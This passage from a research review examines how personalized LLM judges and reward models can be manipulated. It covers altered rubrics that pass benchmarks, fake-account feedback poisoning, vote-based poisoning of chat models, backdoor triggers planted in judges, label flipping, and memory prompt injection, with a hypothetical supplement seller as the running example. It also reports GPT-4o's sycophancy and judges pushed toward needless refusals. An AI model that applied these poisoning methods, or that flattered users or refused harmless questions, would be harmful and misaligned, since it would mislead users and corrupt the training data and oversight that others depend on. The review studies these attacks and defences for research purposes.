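| Helpfulness, real-world questions | 0.728 → 0.732 | 0.619 → 0.524 | 0.635 → 0.583 | 0.611 → 0.541 |
| Helpfulness, creative writing | 0.728 → 0.721 | 0.591 → 0.545 | 0.601 → 0.580 | 0.596 → 0.547 |
| Harmlessness, RMB dataset | 0.686 → 0.706 | 0.826 → 0.547 | 0.822 → 0.605 | 0.731 → 0.543 |
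| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF dataset | 0.674 → 0.691 | 0.698 → 0.627 | 0.626 → 0.594 | 0.669 → 0.630 |

Random guessing would score 0.5, so Qwen3-14B ended up only slightly better than chance on three of the four tasks. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have seen a small improvement on two of those three and a drop of less than one point on creative writing.

When the search ignored the target while rewriting the rubric, Qwen3-14B's target accuracy still fell by 0.9 to 4.7 points on three tasks, though it rose by 2.4 points on the RMB task. This is the closest the study comes to testing accidental harm, but it may overstate the damage from honest editing because, according to Ding and colleagues, every method chose its final rubric by the same rule, which favored low accuracy on the target.

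The other two judges also lost target accuracy on every task, though usually less than Qwen3-14B did, so the effect of the altered rubrics wasn't just due to a quirk of that model. The researchers repeated the search with a smaller Gemma model as the judge and describe the transfer on harmlessness tasks as weaker and more mixed, referring to the gap between benchmark and target accuracy. Target accuracy itself fell in all twelve combinations of task and judge, by 1.1 to 21.0 points.

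### Why the altered rubrics looked good

Reviewers may not notice a rubric that does this much damage. Ding and colleagues showed human raters and two language models the original and altered rubrics without saying which was which. Both models consistently preferred the altered rubrics, and the human raters, who made 30 judgments per comparison, favored them too. One of the models, DeepSeek-V3, had written the altered rubrics and may have favored its own style, but that can't explain the human ratings.

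One altered rubric favored direct answers and penalized context that the user hadn't requested, which is sensible for many questions. But when a user asked how a startup founder might describe their work at a party, the judge switched from the answer labeled as better, which offered several natural phrasings, to one with a single pitch.

The same criterion would count against the balanced answer to our supplement question. The user asked only whether a herbal supplement would help with sleep, so a strict judge could mark down answer A for mentioning side effects and pharmacists and prefer answer B, even though the rubric contains nothing about supplements, sellers or risk.

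One altered harmlessness rubric equated safety with engaging as little as possible with a question. When an assistant was asked whether it cheats at games, the rubric switched the judge's preference to a plain denial over a denial with a sentence about fairness. In the published examples, the harmlessness rubrics made the judge favor short replies and refusals too strongly, so the 27.9-point loss on the RMB task should not be read as the share of dangerous answers that the judge newly approved.

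### Models trained on the verdicts

The damage carried over to models trained on the judge's labels. Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 pairs of answers from each dataset, once with the original rubric and once with the altered one. They then trained chat models on the labels using direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely.

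DeepSeek-V3 compared answers from models trained with the two rubrics, so equally good models would each win 50% of the time. Among 8-billion-parameter models trained and tested on the target data, the one trained with the altered rubric won 40.2% of the time on helpfulness and 41.7% on harmlessness. It tended to give minimal answers and refuse harmless questions. Separate reward models also gave higher scores to the models trained with the original rubric.

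Adding benchmark data to the training did not reliably help. On harmlessness, a model trained on both datasets won only 23.9% of comparisons on benchmark questions, where the judge's accuracy had seemed fine. This is possible because accuracy measures how many mistakes a judge makes, not whether they favor one kind of answer. Suppose two rubrics each lead to 27 mistakes in 100 verdicts, but one rubric's mistakes are scattered while the other's always favor the shorter answer. Their accuracy is identical, but only training on the second rubric's verdicts would push a model to give short answers even when longer ones are better.

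### Fixes that did not fix it

Ding and colleagues tested three common safeguards: adding correctly labeled examples to the judge's prompt, taking a majority vote of three different judges, and requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark. The table shows how many percentage points of target accuracy Qwen3-14B, or the group of judges, still lost with each safeguard compared with Qwen3-14B using the original rubric.

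| Task | No safeguard | Examples in the prompt | Vote of three judges | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Helpfulness, creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Harmlessness, RMB dataset | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF dataset | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but all three judges followed the same altered rubric. The examples had little effect, perhaps because a few cases influence a judge less than a general rule does.

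The second benchmark worked best on three of the tasks but had no effect on the RMB task, where the loss was largest. There, the altered rubric raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the second benchmark from 0.869 to 0.892. The results may also overstate how well this safeguard works, because the researchers chose from rubrics they had already generated and did not run a new search against both benchmarks. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack around it, would run that search.

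### From a shared rubric to one user's criteria

All of these rubrics were shared. Ding and colleagues did not test a personalized judge such as P-GenRM, which writes its own rubric from a user's record. Whether their result carries over to such judges depends on how much an attacker can control the criteria and how well anyone can check them.

The capsule seller has much less control than the attacker in this study. Ding and colleagues could edit the rubric directly, had up to 2,000 labeled comparisons from each dataset, and could see how each version performed. The seller may get one sentence into the buyer's memory. A model then combines that sentence with the rest of the record to write a rubric that the seller never sees. It may write a different rubric for the next question, so carefully tuned wording would probably not make it into the rubric intact.

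The altered rubrics affected judges that the search had never used, which suggests that their general criteria, such as a preference for directness, mattered. A note that the buyer dislikes long explanations could lead a model to write a similar criterion in its own words.

The earlier invented rubric for the cautious buyer shows roughly how strong the note would have to be. It weighted evidence at 40%, side effects at 30% and brevity at 30%. Answer A scored 8, 9 and 5 on these, and answer B scored 2, 1 and 9, so A won by 7.4 to 3.8. If the note only makes brevity more important, and the other two weights stay in the same proportion to each other, brevity's weight has to rise from 30% to more than 63% before B wins. A one-sentence note might not raise it that much.

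Replacing a criterion is much more effective. Suppose the note leads the model to replace the side-effects criterion with one that rewards a clear product recommendation, keeping the same 30% weight. If A scores 1 on the new criterion and B scores 10, B wins 6.5 to 5.0. The weights on evidence and brevity haven't changed, and the new criterion looks like something a real customer might want.

A personalized judge is harder to check. Ding and colleagues' altered rubrics had to pass a benchmark of labeled comparisons, but a single user might supply only 20. At 62% accuracy, the margin of error with 20 comparisons is about plus or minus 21 points, so the operator couldn't detect a loss of 9.5 points. The operator could test the model that writes the rubrics on many users, but that would show only whether it works on average, not whether it wrote a bad rubric for a particular user.

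It is also less clear what counts as a bad rubric. The shared rubrics lowered agreement with labels meant to apply to everyone. If a user prefers blunt answers, a rubric that disagrees with those labels may be right for that user. Some of the measured drop in agreement would then be successful personalization. Hong, Tang and Wang interpreted their reversed labels this way.

The mechanism probably carries over to a planted preference, which can be reasonable in general and still favor the seller's answer on the question that matters. But there is no basis for expecting one note to cause a loss of 9.5 or 27.9 points, because those losses came from an attacker with direct access and plenty of data. The seller does benefit from the much weaker check on the buyer's rubric, and the people who could review it may well approve of it, as the raters in Ding and colleagues' test did.

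## Can poisoned feedback from a few users affect everyone else?

The capsule seller may never get anything into the buyer's record. But the seller can open accounts, rate answers from them, and hope the ratings affect the judge's results for the buyer through the parts that all users share.

### What personalized judges share

Most people rate too few answers to train a judge of their own. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, deal with this by splitting each user's score into a shared part and a personal part:

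rᵢ(x, y) = θᵢ · ψ(x, y).

Here ψ turns an answer into a short list of features, and θᵢ holds the weight that user i gives to each feature. The system learns ψ from all users' pooled comparisons. When users have too little data even for this, a second version sorts them into clusters and trains one reward model for each cluster.

Meta Reward Modeling, with its shared base functions and per-user weights, has much the same structure. In the earlier example, the buyer had a weight of 0.8 on balance (φ₁) and 0.2 on decisiveness (φ₂). The balanced answer, A, scored 3.0 and 0.5 on these, and the advertisement, B, scored 0.5 and 2.5, so A won by 2.5 to 0.9. If the seller's accounts submit many pairs in which an advertisement beats a balanced answer, then after retraining on the pooled data, φ₁ might give A 1.5 and B 2.0. B would now win by 2.1 to 1.3, even though the buyer's weights haven't changed.

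That is a large change to a function that many honest users also train. The buyer's own pairs would also offer some protection, because the system would refit the weights and could reduce the weight on φ₁ if it no longer predicted the buyer's choices.

New users don't have that protection, because their starting weights come entirely from other people's data. With starting weights of 0.5 and 0.5, A beats B 1.75 to 1.5. If false accounts shift the starting weights to 0.4 and 0.6, B wins 1.7 to 1.5 for everyone who hasn't yet rated anything.

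Clustering lets the seller target users more selectively. Accounts that imitate cautious buyers on every subject except supplements could end up in the same cluster as real cautious buyers and change the cluster's shared reward model. The encoder in variational preference learning and the summarizer in PLUS also train on many users' data, so false pairs could change how these systems interpret a genuine record.

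P-GenRM also uses the histories of similar users, or neighbors, so fake accounts can affect its scores without any retraining. Suppose the buyer's own history produces scores of 7.4 for A and 3.8 for B, as does each genuine neighbor's, while each fake neighbor's produces 3 for A and 8 for B. If there are eight neighbors and their average counts as much as the buyer's own score, at least seven would have to be fake for B to win. Deleting the fake accounts would end this effect immediately.

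The numbers in these examples are invented. The experiments below poisoned recommendation systems, chat models, and judges that apply one standard to everyone, so applying their results to personalized judges is an inference.

### Fake profiles in recommendation systems

Recommendation systems have long had a similar weakness. In a shilling attack, someone creates fake accounts that give a product the highest ratings to promote it, or the lowest ratings to demote it. The accounts also rate other products so that they look like they belong to ordinary customers.

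*LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the fake customers. The model generated a persona who would plausibly like the target product, then chose, rated and reviewed other products as that persona. The researchers added fake users equal to 5% of the real ones in three Amazon datasets, or about 172 accounts for books, 135 for car products and 44 for pet supplies. The table shows how often the target then appeared in a top-ten list.

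| Recommendation system | Books | Car products | Pet supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only, NMF | 18.9% | 6.2% | 9.3% |
| Ratings only, NeuNMF | 5.5% | 2.3% | 18.9% |
| Ratings and reviews, combined early | 1.1% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Ratings and reviews, combined late | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

The results don't include how often the targets appeared before the attack, so these figures don't show how much the attack raised that rate. A much older attack that follows fixed rules did as well as the language model on books and better on pet supplies when both were used against NMF. The language model's main advantage may be disguise, since two detection methods had more trouble finding its accounts than those of the other attacks.

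The least active fifth of real users tended to see the target more often than users overall. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the system having less data on them. A personalized judge likewise has less data on new users.

An attack on a shared system can also be aimed at particular people. *AlignPoison* (2026) describes adding fake histories to a recommender that predicts the next item from a user's past ones. The attack is meant to make a target item appear only for real users whose own history reaches a chosen item. Its expected effect is the share of users who reach the chosen item multiplied by the success rate among them. A narrow attack therefore affects fewer people but may be harder to notice in overall statistics.

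The analogy with judges is limited because the seller's product is a fixed item in a shop's catalog, and every fake rating counts directly toward it. A judge scores newly written text, so the seller needs it to generalize from the answers in the false pairs to new ones. The recommenders that read reviews are closer to judges in this respect, and they were much harder to manipulate, though they also differed from the other recommenders in design. Generalization could also help the seller, because a judge that learned to favor confident product recommendations might do so for questions about both back pain and allergies, while a false rating for one book mostly promotes that book.

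### Votes that teach a chatbot false claims

A chatbot user usually can't submit whole preference pairs, only ask questions and vote on the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a user can change the model for everyone. The attacker has an ordinary account and chooses the prompt and the vote, but the model writes every answer.

The attacker words a prompt so that the model is about equally likely to state a false claim or a true one, then upvotes the false one when it appears. Even odds matter because the attacker can't upvote a claim the model never makes, and upvoting one it always makes would change little. In trials, GPT-5 produced the false version 43% of the time, compared with 47% for Qwen 2.5 and 68% for Zephyr, both models with 7 billion parameters.

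For the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. They used KTO, a training method that makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely. They then asked the model about each subject without the attacker's special wording, either as a choice between two statements or as an open question.

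| False material | Poisoned examples | Question | Share of poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 51% to 65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 80.7%, up from 34% |
| False financial news | 100, plus 10,000 ordinary ones | Two choices | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure computer code | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 53% |
| Insecure computer code | 200 of 2,000 | Open | 60% |
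| Made-up animal or false news | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Open | The model went back to its original answers |
| Preliminary test of false claims | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open | 16% |

The higher figure for the made-up animal comes from adding the attacker's target question to the end of the prompt. Scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer relying on such tests would have no reason to suspect an attack.

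The attack therefore worked well when the model was shown the false statement as an option, but poorly when the model had to produce it unprompted. Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest this may be because the model could already write such code and only had to be trained to prefer it. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do, the model chose the false claim in 97% of two-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended ones.

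The weak results on open questions are reassuring for a chatbot, but less so for a judge, which chooses between answers it can see. However, Hillel and colleagues trained a chat model and did not use it to score other models' answers.

The choice of training method seems to matter more than the paper suggests. With direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of responses, the same amount of poison gave 11% on two-choice questions (it is unclear whether this is a rate or an increase) and 5% on open ones. These effects are far smaller than KTO's 65%, though the paper describes them as comparable. The experiment was also limited to small models and a few false claims, and it lacked filters that a commercial service might have. A provider could, for example, notice one account voting 200 times on the same obscure animal.

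### How many false labels does it take?

Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. If so, a larger service would not be safer just because it has more honest users. They attribute this finding to poisoned examples all pushing the model in one direction, while most honest feedback is about something else and doesn't counteract them.

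By contrast, a 2025 theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), found that the number of injected pairs has to grow in proportion to the original dataset. The two findings are probably compatible. The theory concerns an attacker who wants to move a model's whole behavior to a chosen target, so all the honest data counteracts the change. Hillel and colleagues' attacker wanted to change one claim that hardly anyone else was voting on. The seller's case falls in between, since honest users do rate answers about supplements, but they rate many more about other things.

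Before this work, poisoning studies usually gave attackers more control. In 2023, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* used poisoned feedback to plant a hidden trigger, and *RLHFPoison* changed selected labels to make a model write longer answers. In 2024, *Best-of-Venom* injected whole preference pairs, and Wu and colleagues studied attackers who can only flip labels. More recent papers examine how few flipped labels an attack needs.

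*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can often get the same result with fewer flipped labels. In the simplest case, the reward model computes a fixed set of features for each answer and learns only how to weight them. The labels then affect what it learns only through one sum for each feature. If there are many more answer pairs than features, many different sets of labels give the same sums, and therefore the same reward model. The attacker can choose whichever set needs the fewest flips.

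In tests on the *RLHFPoison* attack, starting with 5% of labels flipped, the method cut the number of flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 pairs, depending on the model. On a dataset of about 161,000 pairs it cut them by 20% to 30%, which still leaves more than 5,500 false labels. The attack on this larger dataset also became weaker. The smallest model's answers were 27% longer than normal, down from 55% before the cut. On a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where features outnumbered training pairs, the method did not reduce the number of flips.

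With fixed features, the theory implies that a reward model with more features is at least as hard to attack as one with fewer. A personalized judge that describes everyone's taste with a few shared factors might therefore be relatively easy to mislead, though Kusaka and colleagues analyzed a single shared model. They also assume that the attacker sees the whole labeled dataset, which the seller would not.

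Yang, Xu and Lai study a simplified version of direct preference optimization in which flipping a label always shifts the training signal by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. P-TTT had a similar property, with each past pair adding a fixed amount to the judge's margin. The attacker's task becomes choosing existing pairs whose shifts add up to the desired change. Because no single flip can contribute more than a fixed maximum, there is also a minimum number of flips for any target:

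number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β),

where ‖g‖ is the size of the required change and β is a training setting. A developer could use bounds like this to rule out some attacks, and *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) pursues related guarantees for a simple reward model.

On real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the attack flipped the labels on 7 of 50 pairs (14%) in one test and 10 of 401 (2.5%) in another. After the 7 flips, the trained model was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained model as from the attacker's target. But the researchers had created each target by flipping that many labels themselves, so a solution was certain to exist. The tests therefore show that the method can find a small set of flips, but they don't show that a small set is enough for a goal like the seller's.

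These counts range from 7 flips to several thousand, but they don't show which systems are more fragile. Making every answer longer is a much bigger change than promoting one false headline, and when a target is built from ten flips, an attacker never needs more than ten to reach it.

### Judges with a hidden trigger

*BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) poisoned the judge itself, whereas the experiments described so far changed chat models or measured the cost of an attack. It is the source of the survey's claim that poisoning 1% of the training data tripled the attacker's score.

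The researchers planted a backdoor in a judge with 7 billion parameters that rated answers from 1 to 5. The backdoor makes the judge give a high score to any answer that contains a particular trigger and score other answers normally. The attacker also controls a chatbot that puts the trigger in every answer. The researchers poisoned 10% of the judge's training examples, using a rare word, a writing style or a type of sentence structure as the trigger, and tested three levels of attacker access. Each cell shows the chatbot's average score before and after the attack, with the share of answers that got the top score afterward in parentheses.

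| What the attacker controls | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, as with a web page | 1.3 → 2.3 (1%) | 1.6 → 1.2 (0%) | 1.4 → 1.3 (0%) |
| Text and labels, as with a dishonest annotator | 1.4 → 3.0 (25%) | 2.4 → 4.6 (85%) | 1.4 → 1.7 (10%) |
| Text, labels and which examples to poison | 1.5 → 4.9 (94%) | 1.8 → 4.0 (63%) | 1.8 → 4.7 (88%) |

The 1% result belongs in the bottom row. With full access and the rare word as the trigger, poisoning 1% of the data raised the average score from about 1.4 to 4.6, and 81% of answers got the top score. An outsider with a few accounts can't choose which examples to poison, so the middle row is a better guide to the seller's chances. In that row, the attack required poisoning 10% of the data, and its success depended heavily on the trigger.

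The writing style worked best at that level, but it also did the most visible damage. The judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on normal answers fell from 42.5% to 23.8%, a drop that a developer could notice.

In a separate test, the judge compared two answers instead of rating one. With full access and 10% poisoning, the share of comparisons won by the attacker's chatbot rose from 22.5% to 95%. With an annotator's access, it fell from 27.5% to 25%, so the attack failed. Tong and colleagues tried only the rare word in this test, and a style might have worked better. But most personalized judges learn from comparisons, so this failure is at least as relevant to them as the high scores in the table.

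The seller could use the product's name as the trigger instead of an odd word, because the name appears in every advertisement. This could work if enough false pairs favored answers that mention the name. Honest users who never see the product would notice nothing wrong with their results.

### Users who exaggerate

False feedback can also come from people who don't want to damage the system. If many users share one model, someone with unusual tastes may get better answers by exaggerating them. For example, a person who mildly dislikes warnings could downvote every answer that contains one, to offset the people who want them.

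*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this problem with the tools economists use to study voting. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result for themselves by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. The paper shows that two existing methods for learning from diverse users are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest person can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the example used in the proof, that person disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

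Preventing this completely can greatly reduce the benefit to users. With k people giving feedback, any strategyproof method (one where nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. For ten people that is 10%, and more data doesn't raise the limit. The reason is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. Roughly, a voting rule that can't be manipulated must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. Following one person works badly when everyone else disagrees with them, and choosing between two fixed options works badly when both are poor.

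The proof covers every possible set of preferences, and a method can do better if some are ruled out. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the system can adjust each feature of its behavior independently. They estimate each person's weights separately and use the median weight for each feature.

An invented example shows why the median helps. Five people's true weights for "mentions side effects" are 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.6. If the first person claims a weight of −2, the average falls to 0.16, but the median stays at 0.7. The full method allows for uncertainty in the estimates, which leaves a small incentive to misreport. That incentive shrinks as each person makes more comparisons, as long as the comparisons cover the range of possible behavior well enough.

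Another solution is to make lying costly. Park and colleagues design a scheme, related to auctions, in which what a person pays depends on what they report, so that reporting honestly is in their interest. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical. A chatbot, for example, seems unlikely to charge people for a thumbs-down.

Full personalization should remove much of the motive to exaggerate feedback. If the judge applies a separate standard to each person, someone who dislikes warnings gets what they want by saying so honestly, and exaggerating would only make their own answers worse. Users still have that motive wherever they share a cluster, a starting point or a chatbot trained on everyone's scores.

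Neither approach is designed to stop the capsule seller. The guarantees concern one person with one set of preferences, while the seller may have hundreds of accounts and doesn't care what answers those accounts receive. In the example above, three of the five accounts would be enough to control the median.

### Effects that outlast the feedback

Once a judge has learned a bias, the bias can spread to systems that never saw the false feedback. Chat models trained on verdicts from Ding and colleagues' altered rubrics learned the bias in their weights. It could also spread through memory. If a biased judge keeps choosing answers that contain advertisements, an assistant may store those answers as examples of good work and still imitate them after the judge has been repaired.

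Liu (2026) tested a version of this in *Memory Contagion*. One agent wrote four answers to each task, and an evaluator that favored long answers picked one. The chosen answers went into a memory store, which a second agent read from while doing new tasks. Liu measured the distance between this agent's behavior and that of an agent reading from an unbiased store, with zero meaning that the two behaved alike.

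The distance was 13.18 with DeepSeek V4-Chat (95% interval 9.05 to 21.10) and zero with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro. When a model summarized the stored answers first, the distance for V4-Chat fell to 2.03, probably because summaries shorten long answers. Liu also varied the share of biased memories and found an effect on the susceptible model when only 20% were biased.

A second bias, toward answers that cite authorities, did not spread. The distance was zero in all 15 controlled runs, although the paper's abstract still reports a distance of 11.45 from an early run.

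The experiment was very small, with 12 training tasks and 6 test tasks, and Liu ran the Claude test only once. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret, because a distance of 13 doesn't fit evaluator scores that are supposed to lie between 0 and 1. The results therefore suggest that a judge's bias can pass through memory in some models, but they don't show that newer models are immune in general. The bias was also slight. The stored answers averaged 298 words, against 290 in the unbiased store, which is a much smaller difference than that between an advertisement and a balanced answer.

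Feedback can change a system for everyone even when nobody is attacking it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Hillel and colleagues mention the episode as an example of a known risk of learning from users. In May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

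Those votes came from real people who presumably meant them, so searching for fake accounts would not have prevented the problem. An attacker who wanted a judge to reward agreement could add votes in the same direction that would look much like everyone else's.

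## Can a system tell a planted preference from a real change of mind?

The same problem arises within one user's record, because a planted preference can look exactly like one the user holds. Suppose the cautious buyer has spent months choosing answers that explain risks, and then a request for short answers without warnings appears in a conversation. The buyer may have changed their mind for good, may just be in a hurry, or may be sarcastic after a long reply. The request may also have come from the capsule seller's web page. The words are identical in all four cases, but only a lasting change of mind should replace the old preference.

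Hossain and colleagues built CAPTURE to deal with this ambiguity. An assistant must accept some new preferences to keep learning about its user, but accepting all of them makes it easy to poison. The problem predates chatbots. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) pointed out that systems learning from a continuous stream of data had tools to detect change, but these could not distinguish real change from false data made to look like it.

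### Real changes and passing requests

A system can't assume that a changed preference was planted, because people's preferences do change. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate preferences that a planned experience might affect, once before it and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of these experiences, at least two of the six related preferences had moved by three or more points on a seven-point scale.

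The researchers then tested whether models notice such changes. Simulated users mentioned a life event, such as a promotion, without saying what they now preferred. The model had to pick which of five answers suited the user best, which is much like a personalized judge's job. The questions were chosen to be hard, and the best of 25 models answered 52.8% of them correctly. When a wrong option matched the user's old preference, all 25 models picked it more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options.

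When one added sentence had the user state that their preference had changed, accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Explicit statements are therefore very useful to a system that follows a user's preferences, but an attacker would write them too.

Many requests aren't meant to last. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) had people review 36 possible memories taken from real chats. They judged 21 to be temporary and only 7 to be lasting preferences. Assistants can mistake a temporary request for a lasting preference even without an attack. In *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), a user asked for a two-line summary of a news article, and the model GLM-5.3 Flash saved a general preference for brevity in 45% of cases.

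Such a mistake can matter a good deal. Cahyono also used the article to plant a preference for very short answers without warnings. With the altered article, 93% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers to unrelated questions left out something critical to the user's decision, up from 21% with the unaltered one. For DeepSeek V4 Pro the share rose from 7% to 84%, while the answers of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 didn't change. These results concern the answers assistants write, but a judge that read the same note might well prefer the seller's advertisement, which leaves out the side effects.

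### The limit on simple rules

Two clues are easy to check when a new preference contradicts an old one. The first is recency, meaning how long ago the user last confirmed the old preference. The second is the source, such as a typed message, a web page or a shared file. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that uses only these two clues:

false acceptance + false rejection ≥ 1 − δ.

False acceptance is the share of planted preferences that the rule accepts, and false rejection is the share of genuine changes that it rejects. δ measures how well recency and source separate genuine changes from the attacker's best imitation of them. It is 0 if the imitation is perfect and 1 if the two never look alike. δ is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference, over all sets of recency and source values, between the probability that a genuine change falls in the set and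 the probability that an imitation does.

To prove this, suppose a rule accepts a share g of genuine changes and a share p of planted ones. The cases it accepts form one such group, so g − p is at most δ. The false acceptance rate is p and the false rejection rate is 1 − g, so their sum is 1 − (g − p), which is at least 1 − δ.

If δ is 0.3, the two error rates add up to at least 70%. A rule that accepts at most 10% of planted preferences must then reject at least 60% of genuine changes. Suppose 40% of genuine changes are typed by the user and contradict something the user hasn't confirmed for months, while only 10% of planted preferences fit that description. If recency and source provide no other information, accepting only those cases produces exactly these error rates. A more lenient rule might accept 35% of planted preferences and reject 35% of genuine changes.

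This worst-case result assumes an attacker who knows how the defense works, sees the visible conversation with its timestamps and source labels, and can choose when and through which document or tool to plant a claim. The attacker can't log in as the user or alter the user's answer to a question. A less careful attacker would be easier to catch. But the formula is only a lower limit, and a defender who doesn't know the attacker's strategy may do worse.

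The researchers also measured these error rates against one attacker, using 480 pairs that each matched a genuine change with a similar planted one. The estimated distance was 0.34, so the two error rates had to add up to at least about 66%. A filter that accepted only what came through the user's own messages let in 20.8% of planted claims and rejected 45.6% of genuine changes. Those rates total 66.4%, which matches the limit, so no rule using only recency and source could have had a lower total on this sample.

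### What history and questions add

A system that reads the whole history can use more clues than recency and source. For example, a request today to drop all warnings is surprising if the buyer asked about drug interactions yesterday, but much less so if they have been asking for shorter answers for weeks. Against any fixed attacker, the best rule that uses the full history does at least as well as the best rule that uses only recency and source.

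Hossain and colleagues trained a separate classifier to read the history. On the same 480 pairs, its two error rates added up to 33%, half the limit for the simpler rules. But the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who studies the conversation and imitates the history too.

Asking the user helps in a different way, by adding new information. Let κ measure the annoyance and delay a question causes, and let ε be the probability that the user's answer is wrong. A system that acts on whatever the user says should ask whenever its best guess has more than a κ + ε chance of being wrong. In the CAPTURE experiments, κ was about 0.09 and ε was 0.08, which puts the threshold at about 17%. The researchers caution that the scale they used to measure κ may not match the theorem's.

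In practice, questions have several weaknesses:

- **People tire of them.** In *MemoSync* (2026), which studied how developers manage an AI agent's memory, participants wanted fewer repeated confirmations of preferences they had already stated. A planted preference can look like one of these.
- **Models often fail to ask.** The test by Li, Yao and Zheng included 12 cases in which asking the user was the right choice. Depending on the model and the prompt, four models chose to ask in anywhere from none to nine of them.
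- **People may confirm something false.** In *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people chose between AI answers and then explained their choices. The researchers secretly showed them the rejected answer as the one they had chosen, and 91% of these swaps went unnoticed. A question about a familiar preference is probably easier than one about an unfamiliar text, but a user's "yes" is still imperfect evidence.
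- **An attacker may exploit the reply.** A demonstration on a security blog, Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, got Google's Gemini to treat a user's ordinary reply as permission to save false memories. The theorem assumes that attackers can't interfere with the answer.

### How CAPTURE decides

CAPTURE first uses a small language model to extract possible preferences from each message, document or tool result. For each one, the model records what the preference is, whether it applies everywhere or only in some settings, how long it is likely to last, and where it came from. About 70% of these inputs contain no preference, so the model must also learn when to extract nothing.

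A second model, called the gate, then chooses one of six actions. It keeps a numerical summary of the user's history and updates it with each new input, adjusting for the time between inputs. Forty messages in one afternoon therefore affect the summary differently from forty messages over a month. The table shows how each action could apply to the request for short answers without warnings.

| Action | Effect on memory | When it would suit the buyer |
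|---|---|---|
| Retain | Keeps the old preference and ignores the new one | The remark was sarcastic |
| Add | Saves the new preference as a separate entry | The buyer had never expressed a view on length or warnings |
| Narrow | Limits a preference to certain situations | The buyer wants short answers only while driving |
| Revise | Replaces the old preference | The buyer has changed their mind |
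| Quarantine | Stores the claim but keeps it out of use | The sentence may have come from a web page |
| Ask | Puts a question to the user | None of the other actions is clearly right |

The gate gives each action a probability and asks the user when the probabilities are spread too evenly. The researchers set the threshold for asking to allow at most one question in every twelve turns. In the tests, 79% of the gate's questions were warranted, and it asked in 70% of the cases where it should have.

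Saved preferences go into one of three layers. The stable layer holds lasting values, such as the buyer's wish to hear about risks. The contextual layer holds preferences tied to a setting or project, and the transient layer holds short-term goals. Without new supporting evidence, the system's confidence in an entry shrinks over time by a factor of

exp(−γ × days),

where γ is 0.01 for stable entries, 0.1 for contextual ones and 0.5 for transient ones. After two weeks, this factor is 87% for a stable entry, 25% for a contextual one and less than 0.1% for a transient one. A learned adjustment also affects the result. If the buyer was only in a hurry, a transient entry would soon stop mattering.

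Replacing a stable preference takes at least two messages from the user in separate sessions, or three in one session, and the gate must be confident about each. A quarantined claim can't influence answers while the system waits for supporting evidence. If none arrives within about 14 days, the system removes the claim from active memory. This was how CAPTURE stopped 58% of the attacks it blocked.

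### How well it worked

No existing benchmark contained both genuine changes in preference and attacks, so Hossain and colleagues built one called D-PrefGuard. Its 2,400 simulated conversation histories, each 12 to 20 turns long, fall into five equal groups: stable preferences, genuine changes, harmless confusion such as sarcasm and typos, attacks, and conflicts between a user's wishes and safety. The researchers kept 480 histories from 96 simulated users for the final test. A language model from a family not used for the training data wrote the test conversations.

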